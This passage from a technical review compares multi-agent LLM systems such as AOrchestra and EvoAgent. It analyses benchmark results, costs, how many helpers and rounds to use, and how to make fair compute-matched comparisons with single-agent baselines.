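AOrchestra's coordinating agent, the *orchestrator*, has only two actions. *Delegate* starts a sub-agent with the four parts the orchestrator has chosen for it. *Finish* ends the task and submits the result.

Before each action, the orchestrator's prompt contains the task, earlier subtasks and their results, the available tools, the models' prices and the number of attempts left. Ruan and colleagues allow ten attempts and up to 50 steps for each sub-agent.

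Instead of this history, the sub-agent gets its subtask, the context the orchestrator wrote for it, its own notes and the latest output from its tools. On two of the three benchmarks, it also gets the original question. When it stops, it reports its result or how far it got, and a reviewing model condenses the record of its work into a few points for the orchestrator. On command-line tasks, each new sub-agent starts in a fresh copy of the computer environment, so the context has to include any earlier steps the sub-agent should repeat.

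Ruan and colleagues describe a question from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that call for web search, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The task was to find how many of twelve Chinese zodiac figures in a 2015 museum exhibition have a visible hand. The orchestrator first gave a sub-agent the wrong catalogue numbers, then told the next one to avoid them. The fifth sub-agent ran out of time, but it had recorded that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator added this to the sixth sub-agent's context. By the seventh attempt, the orchestrator's tentative answer was eleven. It delegated further checks and then submitted that answer, which was correct. The run took ten attempts and cost $3.06.

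These sub-agents were given subtasks rather than invented professions, and most of them attempted nearly the same task as the previous sub-agent, with better notes. EvoAgent also works in rounds, but its helpers write a complete second answer for the base model to merge. AOrchestra's helpers gather evidence or change files, and the orchestrator decides whether the work is finished.

#### Results by model

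Ruan and colleagues compared AOrchestra with two single agents (ReAct and mini-SWE-agent), the agent platform OpenHands, and Claude Code, which can use predefined sub-agents. The table gives the percentage of tasks each system solved on the first try. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks.

| Sub-agents' model | Benchmark | AOrchestra | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | GAIA | 80.0 | 66.1 (OpenHands) |
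| Gemini 3 Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.9 | 34.3 (mini-SWE-agent) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | SWE-bench Verified | 82.0 | 64.0 (ReAct) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | GAIA | 67.9 | 63.6 (OpenHands) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 31.4 | 30.0 (mini-SWE-agent) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | SWE-bench Verified | 76.0 | 84.0 (mini-SWE-agent) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GAIA | 60.6 | 54.6 (OpenHands) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 35.7 | 34.3 (Claude Code) |
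| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 68.0 (OpenHands) |

The gains with Gemini 3 Flash are large, between 14 and 19 points. With the other two models they range from one to six points, but with DeepSeek-V3.2 on SWE-bench Verified a single agent scored eight points higher. The smallest gains mean very little, because Ruan and colleagues used 70 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where one task is worth 1.4 points.

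The orchestrator was Gemini 3 Flash in every row, so in the DeepSeek and Claude rows AOrchestra had a second model to plan the work and the competing systems did not. Its loss to mini-SWE-agent came despite this advantage.

Some of the competing systems also scored suspiciously low. Claude Code solved only 22% and 25% of the SWE-bench tasks with the two models Ruan and colleagues tried, far below OpenHands with the same models. This was probably due to poor configuration rather than a real weakness at coding.

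Ruan and colleagues also report how often each system solved a task in at least one of three separate tries. This comparison is useful because AOrchestra can start ten sub-agents within a single try. With Gemini 3 Flash on SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent solved 85% of the tasks in at least one of three tries, while AOrchestra solved 82% on its first. On Terminal-Bench, OpenHands solved 51.4% in three tries and AOrchestra solved 52.9% in one. Much of AOrchestra's lead on these two benchmarks could therefore come from trying again and recognising when an attempt has worked. Recognising success is still a real ability, since extra tries help little if the system can't tell which one succeeded. On GAIA, AOrchestra solved 80.0% of the tasks on its first try, while the best of the other systems solved 72.7% in three.

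#### Context, tools and model choice

The main comparison mostly tests two of the four parts, the instruction and the context. Each run offered only one model for the sub-agents. In the printed prompts for Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench, the orchestrator fills in an instruction, a context and a model, but has no field for selecting tools.

Ruan and colleagues tested the effect of context separately. On 50 GAIA tasks, they kept the sub-agents' model, tools and standard prompt the same and changed only what the orchestrator passed on. The printed averages are 86% with no context, 84% with the orchestrator's full context and 96% with selected context, but the paper's scores by difficulty level imply 84%, 84% and 92%. By those scores, selecting the context gained four tasks out of 50. Passing on everything was no better than passing on nothing, which suggests that irrelevant history did about as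 much harm as the useful parts did good. The sample is small, and only four of its tasks came from the hardest level.

On GAIA, letting AOrchestra's orchestrator choose a model for each subtask saved a little money but lowered accuracy. The system scored 72.1% at an average cost of $0.70 per task with a mixed set of models, and 80.0% at $0.79 with Gemini 3 Flash alone.

#### Cost

The comparison gave all the systems the same number of steps but not the same amount of money. Ruan and colleagues set a limit of 500 steps for each competing system, which equals ten sub-agents with 50 steps each. Actual spending on GAIA was very different:

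| Model | ReAct | AOrchestra |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1% at $0.07 | 80.0% at $0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.9% at $0.19 | 71.5% at $0.91 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.6% at $0.05 | 67.3% at $0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.7% at $0.03 | 67.9% at $0.14 |

AOrchestra cost about five to eleven times as much per task. The step limit did little to equalise budgets, because a single agent can give up or answer wrongly long before step 500.

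With DeepSeek-V3.2, three ReAct runs would cost about $0.08, and at least one of the three was correct on 71.5% of the tasks. AOrchestra cost $0.14 and was correct on 67.9%. This doesn't prove that repeated runs are better, because a method for picking the correct run would add to the cost and make mistakes, but a buyer would want this comparison. With Gemini 3 Flash, at least one of three ReAct runs was correct on only 66.1% of the tasks, so a few extra tries are a less likely explanation for AOrchestra's advantage there. Eleven ReAct runs would have cost about the same as one AOrchestra run, but nobody tested that many.

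#### Two ways to train the orchestrator

Ruan and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a larger one by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples of Gemini 3 Flash acting as orchestrator. Gemini 3 Flash still ran the sub-agents. Accuracy on GAIA rose from 57.0% to 68.5%, while the cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68. The trained orchestrator made 56% more attempts, so it may have learned to keep trying as much as to delegate better.

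Their other method rewrites the orchestrator's instructions instead of changing its weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads records of six runs, with their success and cost, and proposes a better strategy for choosing models and deciding when to delegate. After each of five rounds, the program keeps the instructions with the best balance of accuracy and cost. With the mixed set of models, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.2%, a gain of five tasks out of 165, and the cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. Accuracy was still below the 80.0% from using Gemini 3 Flash for everything.

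EvoAgent has no equivalent of either method. Its prompts for creating helpers stay the same however well or badly the helpers do.

### Sub-agents in deployed systems

AI companies now sell systems whose lead model creates its own sub-agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes one, the research feature of the Claude assistant. A lead agent plans the research and creates sub-agents that search at the same time. Each sub-agent has its own context window and condenses what it finds for the lead agent, according to a passage from Anthropic that the developer Simon Willison quotes.

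In Anthropic's internal test, the sub-agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than the lead agent's Claude Opus 4. They added separate context windows and parallel searches rather than a stronger model. The system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided up the search and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

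The 90.2% is a relative gain on a private test, measured without matched budgets. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, reports Anthropic's estimates that agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, which would mean a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the ...". According to a summary in ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. That supports a large scaffolding effect, although a single agent may not be able to use the same number of tokens as effectively once its context window fills up.

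Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, went further and trained the lead model to create sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the agent swarm of its Kimi K2.5 model. The lead model learns when to create a sub-agent through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewards for good results. The training also penalises starting sub-agents that appear active but do nothing useful. Moonshot reports up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps for Kimi K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the later K2.6. A larger swarm doesn't necessarily give better answers.

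It doesn't necessarily finish sooner either. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators and measured the average number of sub-agents running at once and the time saved over running them one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, with slightly fewer, saved at least as much time. Sub-agents save little time if they repeat one another's work or have to wait for each other, so the time saved depends on how the orchestrator divides the task as well as how many helpers it creates.

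## How many helpers and how many rounds

EvoAgent keeps N helpers in each of T rounds, so a request can get up to N × T helpers. In Yuan and colleagues' notation, EvoAgent(2,3) means two helpers in each of three rounds, or up to six in total. A larger N provides more opinions on the same draft, and a larger T allows more rounds of revision.

### Counting the model calls

The EvoAgent paper doesn't give the number of model calls, but its prompts imply one. A round takes N calls to describe the helpers, N calls to get their answers and one call to merge. With one more call for the first answer, the total is

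1 + T(2N + 1)

The quality check adds N calls per round, for a total of 1 + T(3N + 1). Each rejected candidate that the program replaces adds two more calls, one to describe it and one to reject it. The table assumes no rejections and one merging call per round.

| Method | Helpers | Calls without the check | Calls with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 0 | 1 | – |
| Self-Refine, three rounds | 0 | 7 | – |
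| EvoAgent(1,3) | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| EvoAgent(1,5) | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| EvoAgent(2,3) | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| EvoAgent(3,3) | 9 | 22 | 31 |

The calls also differ in length. In three rounds, EvoAgent(1,3) writes seven complete answers and three short descriptions, while Self-Refine writes four complete answers and three sets of comments. EvoAgent's prompts get longer as N and T grow, because each creation prompt contains the descriptions of all earlier helpers and a merging prompt may contain N complete answers.

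### Results on travel plans

Yuan and colleagues varied N only on TravelPlanner, using its 180 validation requests with GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro. They report the share of commonsense constraints the plans met, such as not repeating a restaurant. They also report the share of hard constraints met, which come from the request itself, such as the budget or a room that takes pets.

Each cell below gives the commonsense score, then the hard-constraint score, in percent. The figures for N = 2 and N = 3 are averages over three ways of merging.

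| Setting | Both models, no check | Both models, with check | GPT-3.5, with check | Gemini-Pro, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent(1,3) | 68.9 / 14.0 | 68.9 / 14.0 | 64.2 / 11.0 | 73.5 / 16.9 |
| EvoAgent(1,5) | 67.5 / 16.9 | 67.5 / 16.9 | 61.0 / 12.6 | 74.0 / 21.2 |
| EvoAgent(2,3) | 62.8 / 12.7 | 67.0 / 15.2 | 65.2 / 13.7 | 68.7 / 16.7 |
| EvoAgent(3,3) | 62.7 / 13.7 | 66.8 / 15.8 | 64.1 / 13.0 | 69.5 / 18.5 |

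With the check, adding helpers or rounds to EvoAgent(1,3) raised its score on the hard constraints by one to three points and lowered its commonsense score by one to two. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the base model is biased toward the user's preferences over commonsense rules when it revises its plan.

The results for each model don't fit this explanation well. With five rounds instead of three, Gemini-Pro improved on both scores, and only GPT-3.5 did worse on commonsense. With more helpers per round, Gemini-Pro lost four to five points on commonsense, while GPT-3.5 hardly changed. If the base model's bias were the main cause, the trade-off should be more consistent.

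Some of these differences may be noise. In one merging variant, the program picks one of the round's answers at random and merges only that one, so the base model receives one helper's answer per round, as it does when N = 1. Yet with two helpers per round, Gemini-Pro's commonsense score was 67.3 under this variant, compared with 73.5 for EvoAgent(1,3). The second helper in a round might be weaker than the first, because it has to be different. If that doesn't explain the gap, two nearly identical procedures can differ by six points, which is more than the whole range of commonsense averages with the check. The EvoAgent paper reports no repeated runs that could show which explanation is right.

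It is also unclear whether the extra calls produced more usable plans, because Yuan and colleagues report the number of plans that met every constraint only for EvoAgent(1,3). In that setting, only two of GPT-3.5's 180 plans and three of Gemini-Pro's met them all.

The quality check helped more consistently. For N = 2 and N = 3, it raised the average commonsense score by about four points and the hard-constraint score by more than two. Without it, the larger populations scored lower than EvoAgent(1,3) on both measures, despite using up to twice as many calls.

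Part of this benefit came simply from delivering a plan. When GPT-3.5 merged all the answers from three helpers per round, the check raised its commonsense score from 56.0 to 65.2. Without the check, 6.7% of requests got no plan. If a missing plan counts as failing every constraint, missing plans account for about four of the 9.2 points gained.

### Merging several answers

The scores below are for the three merging variants, averaged over both models and over N = 2 and N = 3, with commonsense again listed first.

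| Answers merged | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| One at random | 62.9 / 12.7 | 67.1 / 15.0 |
| The model's choice | 63.5 / 13.6 | 66.4 / 14.5 |
| All of them | 61.9 / 13.2 | 67.1 / 17.0 |

Letting the model choose was the best method without the check, but with the check it did slightly worse than picking at random, even though it takes an extra call per round. Yuan and colleagues think that choosing avoids some of the bad candidates the check would remove, but that once the check has removed them, the model tends to favour certain fields of expertise. The differences are small, so chance could also explain them. Using all the answers did best on the hard constraints, perhaps because a plan can then combine one helper's flight with another's room.

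*When Agents Disagree* (2026) contains a simple model of why this step affects the best team size. Adding an agent changes the expected quality of the output by

δ = s × (change in the best answer) + (1 − s) × (change in the average answer)

Here *s* is the system's skill at selecting answers, from 0 (no skill) to 1 (always finds the best). Suppose a new helper raises the expected quality of the best answer by 4 points but lowers the average by 2. With *s* = 0.5, the output improves by 1 point. With *s* = 0.2, it gets worse by 0.8 points. If the system has no skill at selecting, it should use only its best agent.

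In EvoAgent's test with the check, the base model's choices were no better than random ones, so *s* was close to zero. In that case, extra helpers help only if merging can combine the good parts of several answers. The formula doesn't cover this possibility because it assumes the system outputs one of the existing answers.

### Why one helper and three rounds

Yuan and colleagues chose one helper (N = 1) and three rounds (T = 3) for most of their experiments to match Self-Refine, which also ran for three rounds. They describe this as a fair comparison, but it equalises the number of rounds, not the number of model calls.

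The study reports results for the logic puzzles, the word-association game and the image questions only with one helper and three rounds. The tests of N and T left out GPT-4, the strongest text model in the study, and no test used more than three helpers per round.

The other test of T used GPT-3.5 on the trivia-story task, with zero, one, three, five and seven rounds. Three rounds raised the share of correct answers from about 56% to 61%. The next four rounds added little, though they took 12 of the 22 calls that seven rounds need without the check. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the helpers becoming more similar. Another, simpler reason may be that the helpers are all GPT-3.5, and another description can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

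Other systems that generate specialists also stop improving early, although the settings being varied are different. Tian and colleagues varied the number of rounds AgentInit spends drafting its team before any agent answers the question. Average accuracy was 90.7% with one round, 91.3% with three and 91.2% with five.

Tian and colleagues also tested the effect of team size. AgentInit picked between two and three agents on average in the four benchmarks where they report the size. Using every candidate gave 90.2% accuracy, and a random team of the size AgentInit would have chosen gave 90.3%. Shrinking the team therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but it improved accuracy only when the system chose the right agents.

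Vu and colleagues found that ASPEC, which keeps a pool of specialists with memories, worked best with a moderate limit on the pool's size. On GPQA, accuracy was 58.8% with a limit of one specialist, 62.8% with five and 60.9% with ten. They attribute the drop at ten to each specialist getting less practice in a larger pool and so storing less in its memory. This explanation can't apply to EvoAgent, whose helpers have no memory.

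If researchers try several settings on a benchmark and report the best score from that same benchmark, that score is probably a little too high, because the best setting wins partly by luck. Tian and colleagues chose three rounds for AgentInit because it scored best on the benchmarks they report. The effect is small here, since five rounds scored only 0.1 points lower and AgentInit led AutoAgents by 1.2 points.

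The risk would be greater for someone tuning EvoAgent. Gemini-Pro's hard-constraint score was 4.3 points higher with five rounds than with three, but Yuan and colleagues measured both scores on the requests used for their main results. Anyone who chooses five rounds because of this result should expect a smaller gain on new requests. The usual remedy is to choose N and T using a separate set of requests.

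### Accuracy and team size

Early studies disagreed about the best number of agents. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), one found that performance peaked at four agents, another that accuracy dropped significantly between five and ten, and others that it kept improving up to seven or eight. A study that sampled answers and took a vote, without debate, found modest gains up to 40 agents.

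More recent experiments keep the model fixed and vary the team size. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of one to eight agents. As in EvoAgent, a model writes the agents' profiles, which here include a personality, beliefs and an area of expertise. The agents take turns for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent writes the final answer.

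With models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell steadily as the team grew. With models of 70 or 72 billion, it usually rose to a peak and then fell. To test whether longer prompts caused the fall, Li and colleagues padded the conversations with neutral text so that every team size had the same total length, but the peak remained. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.6% with four and 64.7% with eight.

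These figures come from only 17 questions, each run three times. Teams of four agents gave 37 correct answers out of 51 and teams of eight gave 33, which is weak support for what Li and colleagues call a law. They also state the law only for systems in which at least two team sizes match or beat the single agent, so a system that gets worse with every added agent doesn't count against it. The steady decline of the small models is an important part of the result, even though the law excludes them.

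Token use is easier to predict. When every agent reads the whole conversation, it grows roughly with the square of the team size. Over three rounds, two agents produce six messages and together read 15 earlier ones, while eight agents produce 24 messages and read 276. EvoAgent avoids most of this growth because its helpers don't read one another's answers.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ask how many independent opinions a team really provides. If N agents' answers have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

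N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ = 0.5, three agents are worth 1.5 and thirty are worth 1.9. No team can exceed 2, however large, unless the correlation falls as the team grows.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the limit after debate was about 1.2 effective agents on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on hard maths problems. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before they communicated. A low number after debate may only mean that the agents agreed on the right answer. But debate was no more accurate than having each agent revise its own answer, and it used far more tokens.

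Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that three to five self-revising agents are enough on tasks where one agent is right more than half the time, and about ten on harder ones. They also found that a pilot with two, three and five agents predicted the effective size of teams of up to thirty with an average error of 5 to 12%. Such a pilot takes little compute and can help show whether a large team is worth testing, although it predicts the variety of the answers, not their accuracy.

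In Bertalanič and Fortuna's model, the number of answers each agent reads per round and the number of rounds are also interchangeable. Reading four other agents' answers for three rounds produced about as much agreement as reading two for six rounds. EvoAgent's results don't show this equivalence. EvoAgent(1,5) and EvoAgent(2,3) both take 16 calls without the check, but with the check Gemini-Pro did much better with the extra rounds of (1,5), and GPT-3.5 did much better with the extra helpers of (2,3). This may be because EvoAgent's later helpers respond to a revised plan. The agents in Bertalanič and Fortuna's study also had no specialist roles, so the limits found there might not apply to helpers whose descriptions make them answer differently.

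On longer tasks, the best team size again depends on the model. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) tests one, three, five and seven agents on 16 research tasks. Larger teams generally did better, but three agents beat five with Qwen3-32B, and five overtook seven with Claude Sonnet 4.5 after about the fifth task. Cost rose with every increase in team size.

A system can also recruit agents as it finds a use for them. In *Evolve as a Team* (2026), a team that had grown to six agents had a test pass rate 3.6 points higher than the same team cut down to two, and cost about 30% more to run. The comparison probably overstates the larger team's advantage, because the two remaining agents had developed as part of a group of six.

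### Setting the number for each request

EvoAgent runs all its rounds on every request, even if the first answer is correct. A stopping rule could avoid some of those rounds. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes one for debates. After each round, a judge model scores how closely the agents agree, and a statistical test determines whether the debate continues. The rule saves computation but doesn't improve the answers. It can also end a debate when all the agents agree on the same mistake.

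How many rounds a stopping rule saves depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. The debate system in *SMADE-IE* (2026), which extracts names and relationships from text, averaged 1.75 to 2.76 rounds out of a maximum of three, and stopped earliest on the simpler datasets. Because the maximum was so low, the system had few rounds to save on the hardest datasets.

A short fixed limit on debate rounds may work as well as an adaptive rule. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026), accuracy was close to its peak from the second round to the fifth. Stopping every debate after the third round was about as accurate overall as two adaptive rules and used fewer tokens.

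*Meta-Moderator* (2026) reports a more favourable result for adaptive stopping. Its trained moderator decides after each round whether to continue, and chooses the final answer when the rounds end. With Llama-3.1-8B, this scored 2 to 10 points higher on five benchmarks than using the moderator only to choose the answer after a fixed three rounds. But most of that advantage disappeared when the moderator decided only when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer. On the maths benchmark MATH500, for example, the full system scored 35.8%, the version with three fixed rounds 28.0% and the version with voting 29.4%.

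The number of agents can vary in the same way. The system in *EvolveRouter* (2026) ranks 24 agents for each question and uses the agreement among their answers to decide how many to consult. It consulted an average of 2.9 to 7.4 agents, depending on the benchmark, and matched or beat the best fixed number on all five benchmarks. This works for short factual answers, where agreement is easy to detect. For travel plans, EvoAgent would need another signal, such as a merge that leaves the plan unchanged.

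A budget can also set the team size. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) estimates what a call to each available model costs, then selects the models before the task starts. Its formula gives one stronger model more weight than any affordable group of weaker ones, so the program buys as many of the strongest as it can and spends what is left on cheaper ones. The number of agents therefore depends on the budget, not on how many the task needs. Yang and colleagues report costs up to 86% lower than those of three hand-designed multi-agent systems, with comparable accuracy. But the program must select at least two models, so it can't choose a single agent even when one would be enough.

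The simplest way to choose a fixed number of rounds is to run a small pilot. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports one with 50 questions from GPQA's hardest subset. Most of the accuracy gain came between the first and fourth rounds of debate, so the main experiments used four rounds. A pilot like this avoids tuning on the reported results only if its questions are kept out of the final test.

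## What a fair comparison with a single agent requires

Every extra helper or round adds model calls, so a system with helpers nearly always uses more computation than one agent answering once. A fair comparison lets the single agent use a similar amount, but it has to specify how that amount is measured, because two systems can make the same number of calls and differ severalfold in tokens, money or waiting time. The PACE framework, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi published in November 2026, sets out rules for this accounting, and most of them also apply to systems like EvoAgent.

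### Six resources to record

| Resource | What to count |
|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Reasoning text in every call, without prompts and final answers |
| Total tokens | Everything the model reads and writes, including role descriptions and repeated conversation history |
| Money | Charges for using the models |
| Time | Either the summed length of all calls or the wait from start to finish |
| Independent samples | Answers that the model generates without seeing any of the others |
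| Tools and checkers | Searches, code runs, unit tests and other outside help |

The number of model calls has its own entry because it can differ greatly from the number of samples. With three rounds and one helper per round, EvoAgent makes at least ten calls, but almost all depend on an earlier call, so it produces hardly any independent answers. Total model time can also differ from the time the user waits. Three helpers that run in parallel for 20 seconds each use 60 seconds of model time, but the user waits only 20.

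No experiment can match all six resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore asks researchers to name the ones they will match before they look at any results, so that they can't pick whichever makes their system look best. For each of the others, they should give the measured amount or mark it as unreported, which is not the same as zero.

### Four kinds of baseline

PACE sorts single-agent baselines by what the experimenters controlled:

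- A *single pass* is one call. A gain over it could come from the helpers or from the extra computation.
- A *sampled* baseline combines several independent answers, usually by majority vote. It controls for having more than one attempt, but its tokens and cost may still differ from the system's.
- A *budget-matched* baseline has the same limit on a named resource, such as thinking tokens, calls or dollars.
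- A *full cost curve* gives the single agent's accuracy at many levels of spending, for example with votes over one to 16 samples. The experimenters then read off the accuracy at the amount the multi-agent system spent.

These baselines are not listed in order of strength. A budget-matched agent with a poor prompt can be a weaker baseline than a plain vote. The cost curve is the most informative, but if experimenters try many baseline settings and take the one that scores best on the test questions, luck inflates the baseline's score. Fitting a smooth curve or choosing the setting on separate questions reduces this inflation.

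### The directional rule

Budgets rarely match exactly, and many conclusions don't require them to. Suppose a system with helpers answers 70% of questions correctly and uses 10,000 tokens per question.

If a vote gets 71% with 6,000 tokens, it rules out a coordination effect. A single agent with 10,000 tokens could run the same vote and leave the other 4,000 unused, so the best use of 10,000 tokens without communication must score at least 71%.

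If a vote gets 66% with 12,000 tokens and the system scores higher, the result shows only that the system beats that particular vote. Another way of using the tokens might have reached 72%.

If a vote gets 66% with 6,000 tokens, the result is undetermined. The system did better and also spent more.

A gain from helper agents counts only if the single-agent baseline used at least as many resources as the system with helpers. A baseline that used no more than that system and did at least as well is enough to rule the gain out. Both conclusions apply only to the resources that the experimenters compared. For example, a vote among several answers could use fewer tokens but need more runs of a code checker.

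The rule makes gains harder to establish than to refute. A single baseline that uses little compute can refute a claimed gain, but a system that beats one compute-heavy baseline may still lose to others that haven't been tested.

### Splitting a gain in two

The rule follows from a simple identity. Let p_MAS be the multi-agent system's accuracy, p_single the accuracy of a single pass, and f the best accuracy that the system's resources could buy if no agent read another's work. Then

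p_MAS − p_single = (p_MAS − f) + (f − p_single)

The first bracket is the coordination effect. PACE calls the second the compute scaling effect, which corresponds closely to the scaffolding effect defined earlier. The identity holds for any value of f because f cancels out, so it splits the total into two parts without explaining it. Nobody can measure f directly, since that would mean trying every possible single-agent method, so in practice the best baseline tested is used instead.

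In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, a single run averaged 0.670, the debate 0.715 and the vote over the agents' first answers 0.747. Putting the vote in place of f gives

0.715 − 0.670 = (0.715 − 0.747) + (0.747 − 0.670)

0.045 = −0.032 + 0.077

With unrounded accuracies the two parts are −0.031 and 0.076.

This vote is an especially good baseline because its calls are a subset of the debate's, so it cannot have used more resources than the debate did. The true f is therefore at least 0.747, and the coordination effect is at most −0.031. A larger vote might have lowered that effect further.

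The vote did at least as well as the debate in eight of the 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. The debate did better in the other six, but it had also used more computation, so by the directional rule those six are undetermined and aren't evidence for or against debate there.

### How many samples equal a debate

To credit a debate with a gain, the vote needs at least as many tokens as the debate. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds and every answer has the same length. One ordinary sample costs the tokens of the prompt plus those of the answer. The debate makes KT calls, each of which costs at least that much. From the second round on, each agent also reads the K − 1 answers that the others gave in the previous round. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples that use the same tokens:

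k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the answer's share of a sample's tokens. It is close to 0 for a long document with a one-word answer and close to 1 for a short question with long reasoning.

For three agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the formula gives 6 + 3 = 9 samples. A vote over three samples, one per agent, would use only a third of the debate's tokens.

The equivalent number of samples rises quickly with the size of the debate. Five agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 15 + 40r samples, or 35 when r is 0.5. For debates in which every agent reads the full history instead of just the last round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaces the second term with ½K²T(T − 1)r. At the same r, the five-agent debate then uses as many tokens as about 52 samples.

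These are planning figures, to be replaced with values from the logs once the system has run. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a debate with five agents and three rounds, it used about as many tokens as 22 samples, which implies that r was a little under 0.2. Assuming an r of 0.5 would have given the vote 50% more tokens than it needed.

### A separate count for EvoAgent

The debate formula doesn't fit EvoAgent because EvoAgent's agents don't read one another's answers in rounds, and its calls differ in length. Entering one agent and three rounds into the formula gives three samples. Counting the base model as a second agent gives 6 + 4r. Both results are too low for a procedure that makes ten calls.

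The prompts that Yuan and colleagues published allow a better estimate. Let q be the length of the request, a the length of an answer, and d the length of a helper's description. The table assumes one helper per round and no quality check, and it excludes the instructions' fixed wording.

| Call | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | q | a |
| Create a helper | q + a + earlier descriptions | d |
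| Helper's answer | q + d | a |
| Merge | q + 2a + d | a |

The last three calls happen in each of the three rounds. The total is 10q + 16a + 12d tokens, which equals

10 + 6r + 12d/(q + a)

samples. If r is 0.5 and a description is a tenth as long as a sample, EvoAgent uses as many tokens as about 14 samples. For travel planning the number is probably nearer ten, because each request comes with long lists of flights, rooms and restaurants and r is therefore small. The estimate assumes that helpers don't see the current answer, which the paper leaves unclear. If they do, the number goes up by 3r.

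The same method gives 7 + 3r samples for three rounds of Self-Refine, plus the tokens for its comments. If r is 0.5, that is 8.5 samples, not counting the comments. So three rounds of EvoAgent most likely used more tokens than three rounds of Self-Refine, as well as more calls.

### What EvoAgent's comparisons establish

Yuan and colleagues did not compare EvoAgent with self-consistency, a majority vote over repeated samples from the single agent. At the temperature of 0 they used, those samples would have been nearly identical, so a fair test would have needed a higher temperature. EvoAgent still got varied answers because each helper's description changed the prompt, a source of variety the single agent lacked.

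The closest variant to a sampled baseline is Overgen, which Yuan and colleagues tested on travel plans with GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro. The model writes three plans in one response and then produces a final plan from them. On average, these final plans met 61.4% of the commonsense constraints and 10.7% of the hard constraints, compared with 68.9% and 14.0% for EvoAgent. But the three plans aren't independent, because the model writes each one with the earlier ones in its context. Overgen also wrote only about four plans per request, while EvoAgent wrote seven, so the comparison doesn't establish why EvoAgent did better.

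The rule settles some of the travel-planning comparisons. A single call uses less of every resource than EvoAgent, so a single call that does as well rules out a coordination effect on that measure. This happened with Mistral-7B, where direct answering met 64.7% of the commonsense constraints and EvoAgent met 60.1%. With GPT-3.5, both met 11.0% of the hard constraints. With Gemini-Pro, chain-of-thought and EvoAgent each met every constraint for 1.7% of the requests. Most of the other comparisons favour EvoAgent, but they don't establish whether coordination helped, because EvoAgent used more resources.

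#### The running times

Yuan and colleagues measured no resource other than running time. The table extends the logic-puzzle results for Llama-3.1-70B with the trivia stories, the word-association game and the two competing multi-agent systems. Each cell gives the score in percent, then the time in seconds.

| Method | Logic puzzles | Trivia stories | Word association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 50.0 / 318 | 56.4 / 441 | 64.3 / 168 |
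| Chain-of-thought | 53.0 / 443 | 63.2 / 629 | 62.7 / 225 |
| Self-Refine | 53.0 / 942 | 60.8 / 1,098 | 59.3 / 628 |
| AutoAgents | 61.5 / 989 | 69.6 / 1,304 | 68.4 / 770 |
| AgentVerse | 60.0 / 1,056 | 70.4 / 1,518 | 68.9 / 824 |
| EvoAgent | 67.0 / 1,061 | 74.5 / 1,210 | 74.6 / 859 |

The paper doesn't state whether these are totals for a whole test set or averages per question. Totals are much more likely, since five minutes is far too long for one direct answer.

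EvoAgent scored higher than both of the other multi-agent systems on the trivia stories and finished sooner, so extra time doesn't explain its lead over them. It took longer than Self-Refine, by 10% to 13% on the first two tasks and 37% on the third. Its lead of about 14 points on the first two is hard to attribute to such a small difference in time. But Self-Refine scored no higher than chain-of-thought on any of the three tasks, despite taking at least 75% longer, so beating it shows little about how EvoAgent would compare with a single agent that made the best use of its time.

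Matching running time also gives a very different budget from matching tokens. EvoAgent took about 2.4 times as long as chain-of-thought on the logic puzzles and 1.9 times as long on the stories. In that time, a vote could run only about two samples one after another, while the token estimate allows ten or more. Part of the gap may come from the software that served the model, which can handle many requests together and reuse parts of a prompt it has already processed. That software would speed up independent samples too, so ten samples wouldn't take ten times as long as one. Only a test would show how many fit into EvoAgent's running time.

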